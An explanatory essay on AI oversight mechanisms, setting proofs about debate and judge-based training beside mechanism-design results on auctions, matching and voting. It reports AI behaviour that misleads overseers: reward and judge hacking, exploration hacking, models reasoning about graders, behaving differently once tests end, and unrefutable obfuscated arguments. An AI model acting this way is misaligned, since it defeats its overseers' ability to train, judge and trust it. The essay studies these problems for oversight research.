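# Formal Guarantees and Track Records in Choosing AI Oversight Mechanisms

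## Oversight mechanisms and the guarantees claimed for them

An oversight mechanism is a method for judging, rewarding or correcting the work of an AI system. Many rely on a judge, either a person or a second AI system, to evaluate the first system's output. For some newer proposals, researchers have proved that, under stated assumptions, an AI system does best by being honest or a judge of limited ability still reaches the right verdict. Economists have proved comparable results about auctions, matching systems and voting rules since the 1960s, and have since found that people do not always behave under those rules as the proofs suggested. Anyone choosing an oversight mechanism therefore has to weigh both the proofs and the evidence of how people behave in practice, which sometimes conflict.

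### Judging a system that knows more than its judge

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervising a system that may be better than its supervisor at most of the skills the task needs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI agent works for 12 hours in a sealed-off data centre, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. A reader with one afternoon cannot redo the work, and may not even be able to tell whether the agent's justification for it is valid.

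This matters most in training, where the judge's verdict shapes the system. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces many answers. Each answer gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward comes from people's ratings, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another AI model supplies the ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation.

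In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge for a verdict on each answer eight separate times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. Six favourable votes out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. They deliberately used a smaller model for the judge than for the policy, because developers may well end up using last year's model to train this year's.

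Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers tendencies such as favoring long answers or flattery. Noise mostly averages out over many training steps, but bias does not. Training raises the total score, and if bias is the easier term to raise, the score rises without the work improving.

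*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports judge hacking, which is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors, on school arithmetic. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model several times larger than the policy, accepted the answer. Wang trained two small policies against a range of judges, in 12 pairings, and no judge saw the reference answers. With the smaller policy and a mid-sized judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any pairing. When Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward, the larger policy improved by about five points, so the problem for that policy was the judge. The smaller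 policy still showed no clear gain.

It is less clear what makes a judge easy to hack. Kenton and colleagues hold that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. In Wang's pairings, where nearly every judge was at least as large as the policy, the severity of hacking correlated with how well the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones. With only twelve pairings of small models, Wang could not separate this factor from the size of the gap between judge and policy.

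*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human judges are also vulnerable, because training on human feedback makes AI-written research look correct to people, and the remaining errors will be ones they do not spot. The problem dates back to at least December 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that put collecting reward signals ahead of other measures of success. Researchers at OpenAI have since reported on the company's alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about their grader's preferences, with no special prompting. More encouragingly, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

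Debate aims to get better judgments from a weak judge. Two AI systems argue in front of the judge, the judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that debaters will find flaws because they are rewarded for exposing them, and that the judge can check a flaw that a debater has pointed out more easily than find it alone. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, one copy of a model, Alice, solves a mathematics problem and another copy, Bob, criticises the solution. Their rewards sum to 1, so if Alice gets six of eight votes, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Theorems also describe which questions a judge with limited computing power could settle if both sides played perfectly.

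### Rules under which honesty pays

The theorems come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works out rules that would produce it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants say or do into an outcome and rewards. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, recalls the economist Leonid Hurwicz's early picture of a mechanism, in which each person sits at a console with dials and everyone's settings together determine who gets what. A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a mechanism has some property whenever the listed assumptions hold.

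The standard example is the second-price sealed-bid auction. Each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist Vickrey argued in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) that each bidder does best under this rule by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them.

Suppose the item is worth 100 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is either 80 or 120. The bidder gains 100 minus the price if they win and zero if they lose.

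| Own bid | Highest rival bid is 80 | Highest rival bid is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | loses: 0 | loses: 0 |
| 90 | wins, pays 80: gain of 20 | loses: 0 |
| 100 | wins, pays 80: gain of 20 | loses: 0 |
| 110 | wins, pays 80: gain of 20 | loses: 0 |
| 130 | wins, pays 80: gain of 20 | wins, pays 120: loss of 20 |

If the rival bids 80, the bidder can gain at most 20, and a bid of 100 achieves this. If the rival bids 120, the bidder can do no better than zero, which a bid of 100 also achieves. Bids of 90 and 110 do equally well in the table, but only because the table covers just two rival bids, 80 and 120. If the rival bids 95, a bidder who bids 90 loses an item they could have bought for 5 less than it is worth to them. If the rival bids 105, a bidder who bids 110 wins the item but pays 5 more than it is worth to them.

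In the general proof, r is the highest rival bid. A bidder who values the item at 100 gains 100 − r by winning. The bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, because the rival's bid sets the price. A bid of 100 wins whenever r is below 100, when winning is profitable, and loses whenever r is above 100, when winning would bring a loss. If r is exactly 100, winning and losing are both worth zero, so it doesn't matter that ties are broken at random, as in the version in Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025). Therefore no bid does better than 100, whatever the rivals do.

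A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. A bidder in a strategy-proof auction can therefore bid truthfully without guessing rivals' plans or assuming that they will act sensibly.

Most mechanisms offer a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidding one's full value guarantees a gain of zero. Everyone therefore bids less than their value, and how much less depends on what the others will do. Vickrey worked out the case in which N bidders draw their values evenly from the same range, starting at zero, and each cares only about expected profit. If everyone bids (N − 1)/N of their value, which is half when there are two bidders, their strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can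 gain by changing alone. An equilibrium is more fragile than a dominant strategy because it depends on how the others bid. For someone who values the item at 100, bidding 50 is the best choice against a rival who also bids half their value, but it loses to a rival who always bids 60, when a bid of 61 would have won the item and a gain of 39.

The looser term, incentive compatible, covers any mechanism in which truthful reporting is in each participant's interest in some stated sense. Strategy-proofness is the strong form. A weaker form requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest too. It helps to know which form a proposal offers. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, want a debate game in which both sides are honest when each plays its best response to the other. That is an equilibrium claim, so it does not cover a debater whose opponent plays badly.

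It is also unclear what "interest" means for an AI system, whereas a bidder's interest is roughly money. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) discuss several readings in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. The literal reading equates a system's preferences with whatever training has reinforced, while a more cautious one treats "preferences" as shorthand for consistent choices. They add that measured preferences can shift with the prompt, which is a problem for any theorem that takes preferences as given.

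Other oversight proposals use the same vocabulary. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes rules, backed by sanctions, that would make compliance each AI agent's dominant strategy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) offers a proof that, under certain structural conditions, an agent can strategically minimize human oversight and still be safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attaches formal guarantees to a protocol for deployed agents.

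### From a guarantee to a prediction

A theorem about an oversight mechanism can be proved or disproved on paper, but using it to predict what will happen when the mechanism is deployed requires four further things.

1. The assumptions hold in the setting.
2. The participants find the proved strategy and play it.
3. The operator runs the rules as modelled, and keeps to them.
4. The proved property is one the designer cares about.

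Vickrey's argument assumes that bidders do not collude. Suppose the only two bidders value an item at 100 and 80. If they bid honestly, the price is 80. If the weaker bidder agrees to bid 10, the price drops to 10 and the two can share the 70 they save. This does not contradict the theorem, which never covered colluding bidders, but the seller receives 70 less. One assumption behind debate is that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Debate can tolerate random mistakes in these judgements, but not a systematic weakness like the one Wang's policies found in their judges.

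Even where the assumptions hold, a dominant strategy helps only if participants recognize it, and in laboratory second-price auctions people often bid well above or below their values. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews experiments that test whether mechanisms designed to be incentive compatible are so in practice, when people reason imperfectly and have preferences the model omits. With AI systems, the training process has to find the dominant strategy, and it may settle on one that is only better than similar strategies. Buhl and colleagues are more concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They say they do not know how to rule it out.

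The usual theory assumes that the operator cannot cheat. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, drop that assumption. A bidder who offers 100 in a second-price auction and gets a bill for 99 cannot tell whether a rival really bid 99 or the seller made it up. They cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted having charged a trusting elderly customer the full bid on every lot. Vickrey had seen the danger and suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested the problem in a laboratory with two buyers and one seller per auction. When the software enforced the second-price rule, buyers bid about 101% of their values on average. When the seller could name any price up to the winning bid, sellers often overcharged, though usually by less than they could have, and buyers cut their bids to about 83%. Buyers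 had good reason to bid less, because bidding their true values was no longer the best strategy under those conditions.

Operators can also be honestly mistaken about which rules they are running. Li recounts that the programme matching American medical graduates to hospitals once told students that honest rankings were in their interest, although its algorithm at the time did not guarantee this. Google made a similar mistake about its early advertising auctions. In AI oversight, the operator is usually the developer. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch requires the developer to keep judging every answer by debate and retraining the model at intervals for as long as the system is in use. A developer who stopped doing this to save money would be running a different mechanism, without the guarantee.

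The last question is whether the guarantee is worth having. The second-price auction gives the item to whoever values it most, but it does not guarantee the seller a high price, and Vickrey found lopsided cases in which the seller does worse on average than under the ordinary rule. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the judge ruled on whether Alice's final answer was correct, so a right answer counted as a win even if the reasoning behind it was bad. Buhl and colleagues hope to prove an upper limit on the share of mistakes, which is useful where a few mistakes do little damage but offers little reassurance where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

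People working on such proofs already know this. Buhl and colleagues list four claims that a developer must defend: that training has come close to the equilibrium, that the system rarely errs there, that the error rate will not drift in deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Only the second claim is about the game itself. In 2025 they did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for all four.

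The alternative to reasoning from a proof is to look at a mechanism's track record, meaning the observed results when humans or AI systems used it in experiments or in practice. A track record requires no theory of why participants behave as they do, but it too covers only the conditions under which it was gathered, and an AI system that suspects it is being tested may behave differently once the test is over. The track record for debate and related mechanisms so far consists of experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

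## What has been proved about auctions, matching and voting

Vickrey's argument for the second-price auction covers the sale of one item. Economists have since extended it to sales of many items, looked for versions in which the best strategy is easier to see, and studied job placement and elections in similar ways. They often found that one attractive property of a mechanism ruled out another.

### Selling several items

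The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction applies the second-price idea to several items at once. Each bidder reports a value for every package they might win, and the auctioneer chooses the division of items with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment = (best total the others could reach without this bidder) − (total the others get in the chosen division)

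When a Vickrey auction sells a single item, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give an example with two identical items. Bidder 1 offers 12 for one item and 13 for both, and bidder 2 offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each bidder gets one item, because that gives the highest total value, 24. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have had both items, worth 20, instead of one worth 12, so bidder 1 pays the difference, 8. By the same calculation, bidder 2 pays 13 − 12 = 1. Some people regard this as unfair, because bidder 1 pays eight times as much as bidder 2 for an identical item, though both offered the same amount for one.

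Honesty is still a dominant strategy. A bidder's profit is the value of what they win minus the payment, which the formula turns into:

profit = (own value + the others' reported total) − (best total the others could reach without this bidder)

The bidder's report cannot change the last term, so the bidder wants the first bracket to be as large as possible. The auctioneer already maximizes the total of all reported values, which equals the first bracket if the bidder reports honestly. When everyone is honest, the items also go where they are worth most.

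Ausubel and Milgrom also give a version of a theorem by the economist Holmström. Under mild conditions on the values bidders may hold, VCG is the only direct auction in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy, the items always go where they are worth most, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. A designer therefore can't change how VCG behaves without giving up at least one of those properties.

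There are many drawbacks. Suppose a government auctions two radio licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and will pay $2 billion for it, while bidders 2 and 3 want one licence each.

| Situation | Bid 1 (pair) | Bid 2 (one) | Bid 3 (one) | Winners | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at 2 and bid honestly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| The same, but bidder 3 stays away | 2 | 2 | none | 1 or 2 (a tie) | 2 |
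| Bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at 0.5 and bid honestly | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at 0.5 but both bid 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 0 |

In the top row, the other bidders could get at most 2 without bidder 2, either from bidder 1 taking the pair or from bidder 3 taking one licence. With bidder 2 present, they still get 2, through bidder 3. Bidder 2 therefore causes them no loss and pays nothing, and the same is true of bidder 3. The government gives away both licences even though three bidders competed for them. If it had sold them as a single block, the price would have been about 2. Revenue rises from 0 to 2 if bidder 3 stays away, so an extra bidder can reduce the seller's revenue.

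The bottom two rows show how losers can collude. The two small bidders lose if they honestly bid 0.5 each, but if both bid 2, each wins a licence and pays nothing. The licences are then worth a total of 1 to their winners, instead of the 2 they were worth to bidder 1. A single company that values one licence at 0.5 and the pair at 1 can also get both free by registering under two names and bidding 2 under each.

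The theorem still holds, because no bidder in the table can gain by lying alone. The problems disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces the demand for another. If bidder 1 would pay 1 for each licence separately, the auction with honest bids in the top row raises 2. But if even one bidder needs items in combination, the problems can all return, depending on the other bidders' values. That is awkward because sellers accept bids on packages mainly for such bidders.

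VCG also requires bidders who can afford to bid their values. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, bidder A values one licence at 1 and the pair at 2 but has only 1.2 to spend. Bidder B offers 0.8 for one licence, and bidder C either offers 1.1 for one or does not bid. If A could bid honestly, A would pay 0.8 in either case. But if A cannot bid above 1.2, A no longer has a dominant strategy, because A's best bid for a single licence is below 0.4 when C stays out and above 0.8 when C bids. The guarantee also fails when a bidder's value depends on what rivals know, as it might for an oil field. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that VCG is best treated as a reference point for theory and is unlikely to work as a practical design.

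### Making the best strategy obvious

Even with one item, bidders may not see that bidding honestly is best. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily, each bidder chooses when to quit for good, and the last one left wins and pays the price at which the final rival quit. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid in a sealed second-price auction, so standard theory treats the two auctions as equivalent, but people in laboratory experiments play the clock version much better.

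Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at the point where honest play and any deviation first differ, the worst possible result of honest play is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating.

Suppose a bidder in the sealed auction values the item at $10. Bidding $10 and bidding $11 differ from the moment the bidder submits a bid. The worst result of bidding $10 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result of bidding $11 is to win at, say, $3 and gain $7. The sealed auction therefore fails the test. Bidding $11 is still pointless, because a bid of $10 would also have won at $3, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

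Suppose the same bidder is in a clock auction and the price is $7. The bidder can't lose money by staying in and planning to quit at $10, and quitting now gives exactly zero. If the price has reached $12, quitting gives zero and staying in can't do better. At every price, the bidder can see the right move without working out what anyone else might do. Li proved more generally that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone could recognize it as dominant from the possible results of each option, without knowing which results would occur in the same case.

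Obvious strategy-proofness also gives some protection against collusion. Li's 2024 survey shows that no group can make all its members better off by departing from honest play. This result covers only gains from the auction itself. A bidder could still pay a rival to drop out early, and Li's 2017 model excludes such side payments by assumption.

An obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to find. If White can force a win from some chess position, the winning line counts as obviously dominant because its worst result is a win. Strong players still miss such lines, because finding one can require planning many moves ahead. The survey describes stricter standards that limit how far ahead a player must plan, and the ascending auction meets one that requires looking only one step ahead.

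Requiring obvious strategy-proofness can lose more value when an auction sells several items. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron, 2023) considers auctions without randomness in which nobody receives money from the auctioneer or loses by taking part. It proves that no obviously strategy-proof auction of this kind can guarantee a larger share of the best possible total value than an ascending auction that sells everything as one bundle, even when each bidder wants just one item. If ten bidders each want a different item and value it at 1, selling the bundle to one of them produces a total value of 1, whereas VCG would produce 10.

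Randomness helps obviously strategy-proof mechanisms guarantee better outcomes. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron and Schoepflin, 2025) gives a randomized mechanism that achieves, on average, at least a quarter of the best possible total value when bidders value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. It also proves that no such mechanism can guarantee more than 87.5%, whereas VCG always reaches 100% if bidders are honest. Which is better in practice depends on how many bidders would fail to see that honesty is their best strategy under VCG, a question these theorems do not address.

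In *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions*, Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022) study sellers who can serve only certain combinations of buyers, such as a broker with 100 concert tickets and groups that will come only if every member gets a seat. Earlier work showed that a clock auction with neither randomness nor advance information about buyers' values cannot guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value. Feldman and colleagues designed clock auctions that use one or the other, with guarantees that weaken only very slowly as the constraints become more complicated. In all of these auctions, winners never have to reveal the most they would have paid.

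### Auctioneers who break their own rules

Akbarpour and Li asked which auctions give the auctioneer a reason to follow the rules. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can cheat in any way that no single bidder would detect, such as by inflating the winner's bill in a second-price auction. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't benefit from any such cheating.

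| Auction | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (the winner pays their own bid) | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue cannot simultaneously use sealed bids, make honesty a dominant strategy for bidders, and leave the auctioneer no profitable way to cheat. For honesty to be dominant in a sealed auction, the winner's price has to depend on other people's bids, which the auctioneer can misreport. In a first-price auction, winners pay what they bid, so they would notice if the auctioneer changed the price. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent rival bids to push up the price, but each one risks losing the sale because the auctioneer doesn't know how high the real bidder will go. If the auction starts from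 the right minimum price, that risk outweighs the possible gain.

The result assumes that only the winner pays and that bidders' private values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025), even the best first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information about their own costs, although an ascending auction can still work. Akbarpour and Li do not say which of the three properties a seller should give up, but circumstances can limit the choice. Some internet advertising auctions, for example, must finish within milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds of bidding.

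### Matching applicants to places

Hospitals do not auction their training posts, and state schools do not auction their places. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, looked for assignments that nobody would have reason to undo. An assignment is unstable if an applicant and a college would both prefer each other to what they have, since they could then make their own arrangement. Gale and Shapley proved that a stable assignment always exists by giving a procedure that finds one, now known as deferred acceptance:

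1. Every applicant applies to their first choice.
2. Each college provisionally holds the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Each college compares them with those it is holding, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
4. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, each college admits the applicants it is holding.

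The resulting assignment is stable because an applicant who prefers another college to the one they got must already have applied there, and that college rejected them after filling its places with applicants it preferred. Gale and Shapley also proved that every applicant does at least as well in this assignment as in any other stable one.

For a small example, take two applicants and two hospitals with one post each.

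| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South |
| Ben | South | North |
| North | Ben | Ana |
| South | Ana | Ben |

If everyone is honest, Ana applies to North, Ben applies to South, and the procedure ends without a rejection. Both applicants get their first choice, and both hospitals get their second.

Now suppose North pretends that Ana is unacceptable. North rejects Ana's application, while South holds Ben's. Ana then applies to South, which prefers Ana and drops Ben. Ben applies to North and gets the post, so North has obtained its first choice by lying.

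Applicants cannot gain in this way, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that proposes, a result Li's survey credits to Dubins and Freedman (1981). Roth's *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) uses a two-by-two case like this one to explain why no rule that always produces a stable assignment can be strategy-proof for everyone. Only two assignments are stable here, one giving both applicants their first choice and the other giving both hospitals theirs. If the rule picks the applicants' favourite, North can lie as above. If it picks the hospitals' favourite, Ana can refuse to list South, and the only stable assignment then puts her at North. Roth (1985) proved that no stable procedure makes honesty dominant for institutions with several places to fill, even when they are the ones proposing.

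Requiring stability can also leave applicants worse off. Roth gives an example with three people on each side in which two of the proposers get their second choices. They could swap partners and both get their first choices without affecting the third proposer's match. But the third proposer and one of the swapped partners would then prefer each other to their assigned partners, so the new matching would be unstable.

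The existence theorem needs two separate sides. If students are choosing roommates from a single group, there may be no stable arrangement. Couples who want jobs near each other also weaken the honesty guarantee, but only slightly. In computer experiments cited in Li's survey, an applicant had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying under the version American hospitals now use. Honesty is also not always obviously the best strategy, since for some sets of school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reproduce the results of deferred acceptance.

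### Voting

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, that if at least three candidates can win, any strategy-proof voting rule is a dictatorship. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking, and it is a dictatorship if one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. The theorem covers rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner without chance or payments between voters, and it assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order.

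The theorem doesn't apply to VCG auctions or deferred acceptance because their guarantees depend on limits to what participants want. VCG requires that bidders care only about their own items and money, and deferred acceptance requires that applicants care only about their own match. Some voting rules are also strategy-proof, but reformers would want few of them. Majority rule is strategy-proof when there are two candidates. So is electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot, but a candidate with 5% support would win 5% of the time. Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers ballots that aren't rankings, so changing the form of the ballot doesn't help.

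Every practical rule for three or more candidates can therefore be manipulated. The theorem proves only that some voter, in some election, could gain by voting dishonestly. It doesn't show how often that happens or whether the voter would know enough to do it, so it can't rank practical rules. Reformers have to choose between them on other grounds, accepting some failures to avoid others.

The Condorcet criterion and monotonicity are two common criteria for who should win under a voting rule. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, and a rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion if it elects that candidate whenever there is one. An election may have no Condorcet winner, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. A rule is monotone if moving a winning candidate up some ballots, without changing anything else, never makes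 that candidate lose.

Instant-runoff voting, the usual form of ranked-choice voting, fails both. It removes the last-placed candidate and transfers those ballots to their next choices until someone has a majority. Consider 100 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 34 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 29 | Centre | Right | Left |

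Centre is the Condorcet winner, beating Left by 63 to 37 and Right by 66 to 34. But Centre has the fewest first choices, 29, so it is eliminated first. Its ballots transfer to Right, which then beats Left by 63 to 37.

Some of the same voters can manipulate the result. Left's supporters prefer Centre to Right. If five of them rank Centre first and Left second, Left drops to 32 first choices, while Centre and Right have 34 each. Left is eliminated, and Centre beats Right by 66 to 34. The five voters therefore get their second choice instead of their last.

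Monotonicity fails because gaining support can make Right lose. If nine of Left's supporters change their original ballots to move Right from last place to first, Right has 43 first choices, Centre 29 and Left 28. Left is then eliminated instead of Centre, its remaining ballots transfer to Centre, and Centre wins by 57 to 43.

Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. This rule is monotone, because an extra mark can only help the candidate who receives it. It does not satisfy the Condorcet criterion, because the result depends on how many candidates each voter approves. If all 100 voters approve only their first choice, Left wins with 37 marks, despite losing to either rival head to head. If they all approve their top two, Centre wins with 100. Whether voters should approve a tolerable second choice alongside their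 favourite depends on how others vote.

Instant-runoff voting has a different advantage, which is that clones cannot split the vote. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. If one is eliminated, its ballots pass to the other. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) begins with Oregon's 1934 election for governor, in which two Republicans, one running as an independent, took nearly 60% of the vote between them and lost to a Democrat.

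Berker and colleagues describe two other rules, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, that protect against clones and also satisfy the Condorcet criterion. Both use the head-to-head results between every pair of candidates. Both can still be manipulated, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. Hervé Moulin also proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates and enough voters, any rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, including these two, will sometimes give a voter a better result if they don't vote. Berker and colleagues add a test of simplicity modelled on Li's. A rule passes if an observer with very little computing power could follow the count and see that clones make no difference. Instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs pass, but the Schulze method does not.

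## What has been proved about AI debate

The judge of an AI debate cannot check the answer alone, so proofs about debate use computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The proofs assume a limit on what the judge can compute and show which questions the judge could still answer correctly with help from two competing AI systems.

### Debaters without limits

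*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full case for an answer is like a tree containing every objection and every reply to it. The debate follows a single path through that tree to a point the judge can assess, so the judge doesn't have to hear every argument about every destination. If both debaters always make their best move, the judge can tell from the end of the path who was right.

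To prove results about this game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a judge can settle depend on the help it gets.

| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can work out alone | P |
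| One AI system offers a solution | Those with solutions that are easy to check, such as whether a giant sudoku can be completed | NP |
| Two debaters, with more turns for longer questions | Those that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play | PSPACE |

Researchers believe that each class is larger than the one above it, though nobody has proved this. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins under optimal play if

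∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that Alice can find a statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add alternating turns. Computer scientists already knew that formulas of this kind, with polynomially many turns, can express every problem in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must then split that half.

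| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add and notice that 15 is not prime. For a range of 10^100 numbers, about 330 rounds of halving would be enough. If Alice gives the true count at the start, Bob has no winning reply. The guarantee is therefore a strong, dominant-strategy one, because the debater with the right answer can win whatever the opponent does.

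The theorem assumes a judge who applies the rules without error and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies only, and did not expect anyone to train systems that could solve all of PSPACE. With human judges, their case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. They also hoped that training would settle near the equilibrium, but it might instead cycle, with debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to answer dishonest opponents, and then losing to them.

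### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. With unlimited computing power, Bob can count the primes in each half, but a real system may not be able to.

Beth Barnes and colleagues had people debate right and wrong answers to difficult physics questions before judges who knew less physics. Debaters defending a wrong answer could build a long argument out of many plausible steps. The honest opponent was sure that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step, and the dishonest debater might not know where it was either. Barnes's 2020 post *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* describes these as obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

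Saying that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help the honest debater, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument. The judge must either accept the objection and throw out good arguments, or ignore it and let bad ones through.

For example, let N be the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. Alice claims that N is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the range where its smallest factor could lie, and none in the upper half. Quick tests show that N is not prime, so Bob knows that one of these two claims is false. But he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is, and if he could tell at every halving of the range, he could factor N. Nobody has published a practical way to factor such a number. If Bob guesses at each of the thousand or so halvings, his chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 2^1000.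 The judge could also run the quick tests here, but there is no such shortcut for an argument about physics.

This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, because a Bob with unlimited computing power could easily factor N. But a dishonest debater of ordinary ability can produce an argument that an equally able opponent cannot refute, so we can infer little from the theorem about debates between real systems.

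### Writing out the whole computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the debaters as well as the judge. The debaters must finish in polynomial time, and the judge must do far less work than they do. They model human judgement as an oracle, which anyone can question but nobody can look inside. The task is a long list of instructions, some of which require asking the oracle.

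In the simplest version, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the result or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. The judge may need only one human judgement.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol allows for variable judgements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out its rules:

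1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next result is a 1.
2. Each debater contributes to a random number, so that neither can rig it. This number and Alice's probability together fix the result.
3. Bob can stop the debate by disputing the probability Alice has just stated.
4. If Bob does so, the judge samples that one step many times. Bob wins if the average differs from Alice's figure by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins.
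5. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

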